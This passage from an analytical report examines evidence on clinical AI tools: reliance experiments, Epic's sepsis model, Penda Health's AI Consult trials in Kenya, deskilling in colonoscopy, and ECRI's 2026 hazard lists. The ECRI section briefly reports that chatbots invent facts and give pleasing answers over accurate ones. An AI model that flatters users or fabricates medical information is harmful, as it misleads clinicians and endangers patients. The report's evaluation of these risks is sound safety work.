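Several researchers who have run experiments on reliance now doubt that measures of reliance capture what matters. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) make four objections, some of them to their own earlier work. First, real clinicians rarely accept or reject advice whole. They may follow part of it or take an idea from it. Second, a tool can have a different role at work than in an experiment, for example if its advice appears only after the doctor has placed the order. Third, the AI's task may be only a small part of the clinician's. A wrong diagnosis that "misleads" a doctor in a vignette might prompt a test on the ward, which could reveal the right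 answer. Fourth, a tool may be useful in ways unrelated to the decision, such as helping a doctor explain a choice to colleagues.

The third objection, which could change the results considerably, is that a vignette experiment ends when the clinician names a diagnosis. That diagnosis is often provisional in a hospital, and the team has reason to reconsider it if the patient doesn't respond to treatment. A switching rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of patients would be harmed. But some mistakes can't be corrected in time. A dangerous dose, for example, can harm a patient within an hour.

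One trial of a working chatbot also found less influence than the vignettes might suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier did barely better than chance at telling them apart, and the researchers took this as evidence that doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's text. However, they didn't plant errors, so the result doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

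The argument for planting errors is that no other method can isolate the effect of wrong advice. In ordinary use, models tend to fail on difficult patients, whom doctors are also more likely to misdiagnose without help. When a doctor makes a wrong decision after receiving wrong advice, the doctor may have followed the advice or made the same mistake independently. Experimenters can remove this link between wrong advice and difficult cases by choosing at random which cases get wrong advice. No ethics committee would let them give dangerous advice about real patients, so simulation is probably as close as researchers can get to testing its effect in practice.

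Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic experiments, and the intensive-care simulation shows that this is possible. It captured partial reliance by measuring how much the recommendations influenced the dose. The researchers also counted requests for senior help, which might have caught another 9% of the unsafe recommendations. However, each doctor made only one decision about each patient and never saw the consequences. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a test of a voice-based assistant whose suggestions appeared while physicians were still gathering information. It notes that most randomised evidence comes from static written cases or structured tasks, and it also reports a sign of over-reliance.

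### What the experiments can say about rank

Comparing the danger of a wrong model with the danger of a trusting user requires knowing how often the model is wrong, but in these experiments the researchers set that rate. Even an early trial in Japan that used a real AI's output, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, included equal numbers of cases in which the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses contained the right one and in which it didn't.

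| Experiment | Cases with wrong advice | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o trial, flawed group | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Traffic-light trial | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Diagnosis lists in Japan | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Festor and colleagues, intensive care | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | 12 of 50 | 24% |

Researchers use such high rates so that participants see enough wrong advice for its effects to be measured. If only 1% of the advice in the intensive-care simulation had been unsafe, the 38 doctors would have seen about two unsafe recommendations in total.

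Manufacturers can still use these results to estimate a figure missing from their risk files, the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians catch. In the earlier ISO 14971 example, 10% of recommendations were wrong and 5% of the patients treated on wrong advice suffered critical harm. If clinicians catch 83% of the errors, as in the intensive-care simulation, 0.85 patients per 1,000 are critically harmed, and the rating in the invented matrix is "investigate". If they catch only 19.8%, the share that inexperienced radiologists got right despite a wrong suggestion, four per 1,000 are harmed and the rating is "unacceptable". Because a manufacturer could cite either experiment and get a different rating, it needs one with its own users and the kinds of error its own model makes.

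The trial by Jabbour and colleagues allows a rough calculation of how often a model must be wrong before it does more harm than good. Standard predictions raised accuracy by 4.4 points and biased ones lowered it by 11.3. If a share q of the predictions is biased, the gains and losses cancel out when

4.4 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q

q = 4.4 ÷ 15.7 ≈ 0.28

Clinicians would be more accurate on average with the tool as long as fewer than 28% of its predictions were biased. That average could hide an injustice if the bias affected one group of patients, because they would bear all the losses in accuracy while everyone else benefited.

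This trial also comes closest to directly comparing improvements to the model with improvements to the display, because the researchers varied both. Accuracy was about 16 points lower with biased predictions than with standard ones, and adding explanations did not reduce the loss, so the quality of the model mattered much more than the explanations in this experiment. But the researchers chose how biased to make the model and which explanations to show. With a milder bias and a display like the traffic light, the display might have mattered more. A fairer comparison would use the errors a tool makes in practice and allow the same budget for improving the model as for improving the display.

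The high error rates may also make clinicians check advice more carefully than they would in practice. Doctors who receive a dangerous recommendation in one case out of three have good reason to stay alert, but they may stop looking for errors once a tool has been right 200 times in a row. The researchers tried to build trust by starting with correct advice, but for only one case in the intensive-care simulation and ten in the mammogram experiment. If vigilance fades over months of good advice, doctors in practice will catch a smaller share of rare errors than these experiments suggest. A one-hour session is too short to measure the difference.

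## What happened when tools were used in hospitals and clinics

When hospitals and clinics use a tool for months, researchers can see how often the model makes mistakes in practice, how staff fit its alerts around their other work, and whether staff respond differently as they get used to the tool. They can't see this in a one-hour experiment. But hospitals rarely change one thing at a time. A new model often comes with a new screen, extra training and a revised protocol, and staffing may change in the same months. If patients then do better or worse, researchers may be unable to tell which change was responsible.

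### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its predictions against 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Discrimination is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

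Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms.

Epic disputed the findings, and part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise. A billing code can confirm that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but a nurse needs a warning before it starts.

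Michigan's result wasn't unusual. The meta-analysis combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and produced a figure of 0.65. But results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for published tests of the model.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that one cause was using antibiotic orders as an input. Rismani and colleagues found a very similar hazard in the model for premature babies, which could learn to detect a doctor's suspicion of illness instead of the illness itself.

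Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different kind of algorithm that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it this way. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

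The new figures may somewhat overstate the second version's performance, because staff were already receiving its alerts when the researchers collected the data. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction and a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, making the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. (An alert could also lead to treatment that prevents organ dysfunction, in which case a useful warning would count as a false alarm.) The first version ran silently during the test, so it couldn't influence orders, and the comparison may therefore favour the second. However, sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

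The second version can't make reliable predictions in the first hour unless the results of a complete blood count are available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, these were 30% of all sepsis cases. The researchers set the alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, which is only about 42% of the total:

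0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

A hospital could reduce this gap by running blood tests sooner, without changing the model at all.

### More alerts from an unchanged model

The number of alerts can also rise when nobody has touched the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first version as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the hospitals' first cases, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day. Three weeks after, 21% did. The total number of alerts rose by less, from 953 to 1,363 a day, because the hospitals had 35% fewer patients:

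0.65 × 2.19 ≈ 1.43, an increase of 43%

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the extra alerts were algorithmic errors. The model had learned from patients without COVID-19, which may have led to false alerts. But hospitals had also cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. The researchers documented only a workload problem, and switching off the alerts solved it but also removed any true warnings.

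### How a fairly good model produces mostly false alarms

Figures for Epic's second version at the University of Michigan show how false alarms can outnumber true ones. After the exclusions, 4.1% of patients there developed sepsis. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 60% of them and wrongly flagged about 17% of everyone else. For every 1,000 patients, that gives:

True alerts: 41 × 0.60 ≈ 25

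False alerts: 959 × 0.17 ≈ 163

Share of alerts that are true: 25 ÷ (25 + 163) ≈ 13%

The model also misses about 16 patients with sepsis. Its AUROC at Michigan was a respectable 0.82, but so few patients have sepsis that even a modest error rate among the others produces many more false alerts than true ones. If 10% of patients had sepsis and the error rates stayed the same, there would be 60 true alerts and 153 false ones, so 28% of alerts would be true.

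A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more patients, and Michigan can't just copy another hospital's threshold. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's.

This calculation counts each patient once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same person repeatedly. Wong and colleagues counted each prediction separately and found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to identify one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the rest more accurate.

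The burden of sepsis alerts depends on the model's accuracy, the alert threshold, how often the alert repeats and how rare sepsis is on the ward. A risk analyst could reasonably list accuracy under "algorithm" and repetition under "interface", but the nurse experiences the combined effect of all four factors as a single series of interruptions.

### What staff do with the alerts

Clinicians ignore or override 49% to 96% of decision-support alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026). These figures aren't limited to AI tools, and they don't separate mistaken overrides from correct ones, such as overriding a false alarm.

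At Duke University's health system, frontline nurses ignored 86% of the alerts from an early-warning score that adds up points for seven vital signs. Suppose nurses at Michigan ignored sepsis alerts at the same rate. About 87% of those alerts are false, so in principle every alert they ignored could be a false one, and no patient would suffer. But if they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones, they would also ignore 86% of the 25 true alerts and respond to only three or four. A model that detects 60% of sepsis cases would then prompt a response in about 8%:

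0.60 × 0.14 ≈ 0.08

Nurses' actual behaviour probably lies between these extremes. They have information about their patients that the model doesn't have, but a nurse who has just dismissed six false alarms has less reason to respond quickly to the next one.

Deaths and unexpected transfers to intensive care did not change at Duke University Hospital after the alerts began, even though the score had good accuracy. Nurses said they didn't understand how the score worked or how to use it, and that alerts they had dismissed kept coming back for the same patient. The hospital switched the score off in 2019 and later replaced it with a machine-learning model that uses more than 40 inputs.

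The replacement also shows red, yellow or green instead of a number, is meant for use at shift changes instead of firing continuously, and is aimed mainly at the charge nurse instead of the bedside nurse. These changes were sensible responses to the complaints, but if nurses use the new system more, the hospital won't know how much of the increase came from the better model. Sperber and colleagues are studying the difference by asking staff and developers to map what affects adoption. This may produce good explanations but can't isolate the effect of each change.

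An alert system that burdens staff with many alerts may still do more good than harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and reports that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). Some of those hospitals may have improved their sepsis care in other ways at the same time. Still, alerts that lead to earlier treatment for a few very ill patients could be worth many unnecessary checks, as long as staff keep responding to them.

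### A rollout in Kenya that changed the result

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the effect of a tool called AI Consult grew after managers worked on how clinicians used it, although the language model stayed the same. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes the first version of the tool as a button that clinicians pressed for feedback. They used it in about 60% of visits.

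In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that runs in the background and reviews each stage of the visit as the clinician documents it. A green tick means it found no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to open. Red advice appears in a pop-up. The clinician must acknowledge this advice before continuing but doesn't have to follow it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had this version with 49 who didn't. Penda had assigned them at random within its clinics. Between January 30 and April 18, the two groups handled about 39,600 visits (the group totals add up to 39,579, but the abstract gives 39,849). A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits had involved the tool, then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

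| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Investigations | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that raters found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

In the first month, the tool made no statistically clear difference to diagnosis or treatment. It also ran silently for the clinicians who didn't have access, so Penda could compare how often each group finished a visit with a red warning unresolved. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings hardly affected what clinicians did. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, coached clinicians individually and told them how they ranked on unresolved warnings. The rate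 fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other.

In addition to the coaching, engineers cut the software's average response time to under three seconds, because slow responses during the first month had made some advice arrive too late. Late advice had also been a problem in earlier trials of the design. When it appeared only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Penda also revised the model's instructions so that it stopped asking for tests the clinics couldn't perform.

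Random assignment makes the comparison between the two groups fairly reliable, but Penda didn't randomise the coaching or the faster software. Chance could also explain some of the growth in the effect. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives P values of about 0.07 for the change in the treatment result and 0.18 for diagnosis, so neither is statistically significant. The much larger fall in unresolved warnings is better evidence that the rollout changed behaviour.

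Part of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. The raters saw only what clinicians had written, and Penda ranked clinicians on clearing red warnings, which gave them a reason to write whatever would clear one. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

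A separate trial began at Penda four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because patients were unevenly spread. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the other.

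The researchers estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Clinicians with the tool wrote better diagnoses and treatment plans, but again this did not clearly benefit patients. Treatment failure was rarer than the researchers expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. The trial also added no incentives to use the tool, and some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from it during the earlier rollout.

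An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 634 of those followed alerts it had rated safe and appropriate, since only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse.

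Clinicians in these clinics failed to act on good advice much more often than bad advice could have harmed patients. Researchers who plant errors in the advice create the opposite problem, in which clinicians follow bad advice. Training clinicians to be more sceptical might make them ignore more good advice. But one piece of unsafe advice could do more damage than many missed improvements, so counting cases doesn't settle which problem is more dangerous. Penda's method of raising compliance would also make clinicians more likely to follow unsafe advice, unless they could recognise it.

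### A sound score with an alarming label

A display can bias a decision even when the model has estimated the risk correctly. Nguyen, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Design and development of a machine-learning-driven opioid overdose risk prediction tool*, encountered this problem at University of Florida Health. When a primary care physician is about to prescribe an opioid, the tool warns that the patient may overdose in the next three months and offers an order for naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose.

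The first design labelled patients "high risk" and used a red pointer. Physicians who saw it said they would send such patients straight to an addiction or pain specialist, but the designers wanted them to assess the patients carefully and continue close follow-up in primary care. One physician asked "higher than what?" when told that a patient's risk was ten times higher.

The designers changed the label to "elevated risk", made the recommended actions more prominent and gave the risk as 1 in 125. At that rate, 124 of every 125 flagged patients will not overdose in the period, so a physician who stopped prescribing to all of them would disrupt many people's care to protect one. In the next round of tests, none of the four physicians said they would dismiss an existing patient or suddenly stop the drug, and three ordered naloxone.

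Nguyen and colleagues conclude that "1 in 125" is clearer than a percentage such as 2%. Their examples don't show this, because 1 in 125 is 0.8%, less than half the risk. Physicians may have reacted more calmly because the risk was lower, not because of the format. Only 13 physicians took part, different physicians saw different designs, and they were recalling past cases rather than treating patients. The sessions are good evidence that the original display could mislead someone, but they can't show how often it would or how well the new one works.

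The tests also exposed a fault unrelated to risk wording. One physician chose to order naloxone and then ticked a box saying they would discuss the alert with the patient. Ticking the box switched the order to "do not order". In a clinic, the patient might have gone home without the drug, even though the score was right and the physician had accepted the advice.

Militello, Diiulio and Wilson (2025), who all also worked on the Florida project, draw broader lessons from designing a machine-learning tool in *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias*. They argue that bias doesn't come only from the algorithm, that designers can find errors of interpretation before release, and that the way a tool communicates risk can have unexpected effects. Their argument matters for the hazard analyses described earlier because a team that tested only the model for bias would have approved the original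 Florida display.

### When clinicians get out of practice

Colonoscopy provides some measured evidence that clinicians may lose skill after using AI. During the procedure, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Doctors there then performed some examinations with AI and some without.

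The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Venet Osmani, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI. The patients also differed between the periods, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose an ability, so they may instead have become less attentive when no software was prompting them. A hospital could perhaps reverse that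 more easily than a real loss of skill, but either would lead doctors to miss adenomas.

Penda's data suggest the opposite. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red at one or more stages fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes before the tool corrected them. The clinicians might also have learned which phrases avoided a red response, and nobody tested them after taking the tool away.

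The design of the two tools could explain some of the difference. AI Consult gives feedback after clinicians have written down their own judgement, so they still practise making one. The colonoscopy system highlights growths while the doctor is looking for them, which leaves fewer to find unaided. This is only a plausible explanation, because the tasks, clinicians and measurements all differed. If it is right, the timing of advice affects skill as well as the immediate decision.

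Skill loss would make over-reliance a risk that grows after a regulator has approved the tool. To catch a wrong recommendation, a clinician must both check it and know enough to recognise the mistake. The earlier invented example produced 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 recommendations, with clinicians accepting 40% of the wrong advice. Suppose that after three years they have lost some skill and accept 60%:

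1,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 60 wrong decisions

The model hasn't changed, so repeating the original accuracy test would show nothing new. The manufacturer's estimate of how many errors clinicians catch would be out of date, and so would any ranking based on it. Patients would also be worse off whenever the software was unavailable.

Clinicians may not notice such a slow change. In *Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, Herter, Khuc and colleagues (2026) surveyed Dutch primary care staff who had used a tool for treating urinary infections for four months in 2018. Two-thirds trusted its output. A companion study had linked the tool to more successful treatment, but 66% of those surveyed were unsure whether it had improved patients' outcomes. If staff can't see an improvement in their own patients, they could easily miss a gradual decline in their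 performance.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are already introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. A hospital could test whether such safeguards work by having clinicians assess some cases without the tool each year, and by including wrong advice in simulated cases to see how much they still catch. It would need to take the first measurements before introducing the tool, because later results need a baseline from clinicians who have not yet used it.

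## Expert hazard lists and clinician surveys

Testing clinicians' skills takes years to produce a useful result, and hospitals have to decide which risks deserve attention before then. Many consult expert lists. ECRI, a US nonprofit that tests medical devices, investigates accidents and advises hospitals on safety, publishes two such lists each year, one on technology and one on patient safety in general. AI ranked first on both lists in 2026.

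### How ECRI chooses its ten hazards

ECRI's engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts nominate topics for the technology list. They draw on accident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and thousands of problem reports. Staff from across the organisation and outside advisers then choose ten. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), they weigh factors such as these:

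- **Severity:** how likely the hazard is to cause serious injury or death.
- **Frequency:** how likely the hazard is and whether it occurs often.
- **Breadth:** whether it could affect many facilities or many patients.
- **Insidiousness:** whether it is hard to recognise or could cause further errors before anyone notices.
- **Public profile:** whether it is likely to attract publicity or the attention of regulators.
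- **Preventability:** whether anyone can take practical steps against it now.

Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other five factors can be enough to include it. A preventable hazard could therefore qualify because of publicity alone. ECRI explains that it chooses the topics its experts think need attention now, which are not necessarily the most frequent or the most severe.

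The patient-safety list comes from ECRI and its affiliate, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices. Board papers from Tahoe Forest Hospital in California, *2026-05-27 Board Quality Committee Meeting* (2026), reproduce the report and its method. Staff propose topics, and members and the public can too. A team of experts then judges each topic by the first five factors above, some of which have different meanings here. Severity means how serious the harm would be, and profile means how much pressure the issue would put on an organisation.

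ECRI names these factors in the public versions of both lists but gives no scores or weights, so outsiders can't tell how far the top entry ranked above the others or which factor put it there. Members can read a technology report with more detail on each hazard and advice on reducing it.

ECRI published the 2026 technology list on January 21, 2026. The 2027 edition does not appear to have come out by December 4.

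### Misuse or a wrong answer?

The top technology hazard for 2026 is "the misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare". "Misuse" refers to what users do, but much of the description concerns the software, which can invent facts, repeat biases from its training data and give pleasing answers instead of accurate ones.

ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026) reports that ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode, which carries current away from the body during electrosurgery, could go over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said it could, and following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. ECRI calls this misuse, apparently because these chatbots were not designed for healthcare, though an analyst could easily record it as an algorithmic error.

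The word also fits the remedies ECRI can offer its readers. General-purpose chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, so ECRI tells hospitals to set up AI committees, train clinicians and audit the tools, and tells users to check answers with a knowledgeable source. Elsewhere in its technology brief, ECRI writes that an engineering solution that removes a hazard is always preferable to training. But a hospital can't redesign ChatGPT, so it has to rely mostly on weaker controls such as training.

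The entry covers only some of the tools clinicians use. ECRI tested general-purpose chatbots and excluded products made for health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. One excluded product was Open Evidence, which draws on medical journals and is open only to physicians. The entry also covers patients who look up their own symptoms. Its top ranking is therefore weak evidence about the risks of sepsis alerts or software that reads scans.

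Interface problems appear ninth on ECRI's list, under technology designs or settings that lead staff into unsafe ways of working. ECRI's examples include systems that fail to exchange data and default settings that don't suit the patients. The ninth entry covers all medical technology, and the first, on chatbots, includes model errors as well as misplaced trust, so the ranking doesn't show whether ECRI considers misplaced trust a greater hazard than poor interface design.

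### What the diagnosis entry combines

"Navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma" heads the patient-safety list. The entry includes nearly every source of risk that hazard analysts try to separate.

| Source of risk | What the entry describes |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic error | Models missed 66% of critical or deteriorating conditions in synthesized cases |
| Training data | Biased data lead to wrong diagnoses, and a lack of data makes some cancers and rare diseases harder to detect |
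| Over-reliance | Doctors fail to double-check or challenge a recommendation |
| Skill loss | Clinicians lose diagnostic skills, and trainees may never develop them |
| Governance | Liability is uncertain, and events go unreported because staff can't tell whether AI contributed |

ECRI does not list interface design among the dangers, but it advises hospitals to evaluate how usable a tool is and how it fits into clinical work. ECRI's summary, *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma*, adds that weak governance, oversight and training can create the conditions for misdiagnosis.

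ECRI groups biased algorithms, over-reliance and missing governance in one entry, which it ranks above rural hospital closures and staff shortages. It does not rank these risks against one another, so a manufacturer can't use the entry to decide whether to spend money on the model or the interface.

The evidence behind the entry is also mixed. The 66% figure measures how often models missed conditions in artificial cases, and clinicians using those models might have noticed some of the conditions themselves. For automation bias, ECRI cites the bowtie analysis by Abdelwanis and colleagues, who did not measure how often the bias harms patients. The bowtie analysis and the ECRI list are therefore not fully independent warnings about over-reliance.

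ECRI also cites a survey of nearly 1,200 physicians in which the share using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024. This growth is a good reason to pay more attention to AI, because a fault in a widely used tool can reach more patients. But the survey measured how many physicians use AI, and the number of patients harmed could have risen faster or slower.

### How news and headings shape a list

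Publicity can change the order of two hazards even when nothing about their danger has changed. Suppose an analyst scores a sepsis model that misses patients and a chatbot that gives wrong advice from 1 to 5 on severity, frequency, breadth and insidiousness. The sepsis model totals 15 and the chatbot 13. The analyst then adds a score for public profile, giving 1 to the little-known sepsis model and 5 to the famous chatbot:

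Sepsis model: 15 + 1 = 16

Chatbot: 13 + 5 = 18

These scores are invented, and ECRI does not say whether it adds scores. Including publicity is reasonable if the aim is to help hospital managers, who have to answer questions about whatever is in the news, but publicity is a poor guide to how many patients are harmed. The list also generates news coverage, which could raise a listed hazard's profile the following year.

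ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* ranks "Risks with AI-enabled health technologies" first. A year later, the top entry was about misuse. ECRI warned of biased models in both years, so the change is partly one of emphasis.

Insufficient governance of AI ranked second in the 2025 patient-safety list, reproduced in ECRI's *Ensuring Safe AI Use in Healthcare*. The 2026 list includes governance as part of the diagnosis entry instead of listing it separately. This change doesn't mean that hospitals have solved the governance problem. ECRI cautions readers of the technology list that a hazard missing from it may still deserve attention.

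Journalists reword the headings again. Fierce Healthcare's headline, *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*, turns a "dilemma" about AI in diagnosis into misdiagnoses that AI causes. TechTarget's *ECRI*, an article about both lists, changes the misuse of chatbots to "overreliance on patient-facing chatbots". Someone who reads only one of these articles might blame the model or the user, depending on which one they read.

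### What clinicians worry about

Clinician surveys collect the views of people who use the tools, but the answers depend on the questions. A 2026 survey of US doctors and nurses reportedly found that 74% worried about losing skills and 74% worried about AI inventing information. These figures are second-hand and come without a sample size or question wording, so they deserve little weight.

Even taken at face value, the tie gives no support for ranking human reliance above model error. If the same people answered both questions, many of them must have had both worries:

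74% + 74% − 100% = 48%

At least 48% of respondents would have been worried about both, and as many as 74% could have been. Asking them to choose the more serious problem might have put one clearly ahead, but it would still have measured concern, and a nurse can worry a great deal about something that rarely happens. The two categories are also broader than skill loss and invented information, since they include clinicians who rely too much on a tool without having lost any skill and models that miss a diagnosis without inventing anything.

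Interviews let people explain how a tool could fail in their own workplace. In *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026) report interviews with 18 people about software that predicts liver and kidney problems during chemotherapy. The software analyses blood tests from the third and fourth treatment cycles. Its developers hoped low-risk patients could then have fewer tests.

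The interviews showed that hospital protocols required staff to review blood results before every treatment cycle, even for a patient with no sign of risk. One lead pharmacist said that nurses followed the written protocol strictly. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would therefore save no tests until the hospital changed its rules, an obstacle that testing the model's accuracy would not have revealed. Participants also described late results from outside laboratories, sometimes in formats that were hard to add to the patient's electronic record.

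They also wanted evidence that the model worked for different drugs, cancers and groups of patients, and they questioned whether it could detect how patients' behaviour affects their risk. Ercia and colleagues did not ask them to rank these concerns. The participants had never used the software in practice, so their comments are useful predictions about adoption but do not describe any observed benefit or harm to patients.

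The sample was also narrow. Of the 18 participants, 11 were interviewed individually and seven joined a focus group. Six of the 11 interviewees were pharmacists and only one was a doctor. Both interviewers worked for the company that built the software's web platform, which may have made some participants more polite about the software. The study appeared in 2026, but the interviews took place between July and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Clinicians might raise different concerns today, even about a tool that isn't a chatbot.

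### Safety concerns in 140 studies

In their review of clinicians working with AI, Strong and colleagues found that 31 of 140 studies (22%) raised patient-safety concerns. This figure reflects what researchers discussed, not a rate of harm, and the other 109 studies are not evidence of safety. The reviewers concluded that researchers often discuss safety but rarely test it.

The reviewers describe two linked ways in which a model's error can reach a patient. The clinician may act directly on a wrong recommendation. Interacting with the model can also make the clinician more likely to accept the error, for example through automation bias, time pressure or anchoring (staying too close to the first answer one sees). Both can contribute to the same injury, so their account gives no reason to rank one above the other.

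The review also cites an interview study in intensive care about clinicians who are "out of the loop". With more automation, they may become less able to notice and respond to a system's errors. The Polish colonoscopy study raised a similar concern about lost skills. However, few of the reviewed studies mentioned skill loss, and none followed clinicians over time to evaluate it systematically.

The remedies that researchers propose are another kind of expert opinion. Explanations were the most popular, with 24 studies suggesting them, compared with 14 for training and 11 for ways to challenge or override the tool. Only six proposed continued monitoring for declining performance. Popularity is a poor guide to what works. Among the 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy, but 22 found that the format mattered and that some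 formats increased mental effort or over-reliance. (Some studies reported both.)

### Early warnings without a count

Experts can identify a danger before it has hurt anyone. ECRI asked a chatbot one question about an electrode and received advice that might burn a patient. A regulator waiting for injury reports would have learned of this risk later, if at all. Staff can add details about local work that outsiders don't know, such as a protocol that cancels out a tool's benefit. Hazard analysts could use both kinds of knowledge to find scenarios they have missed.

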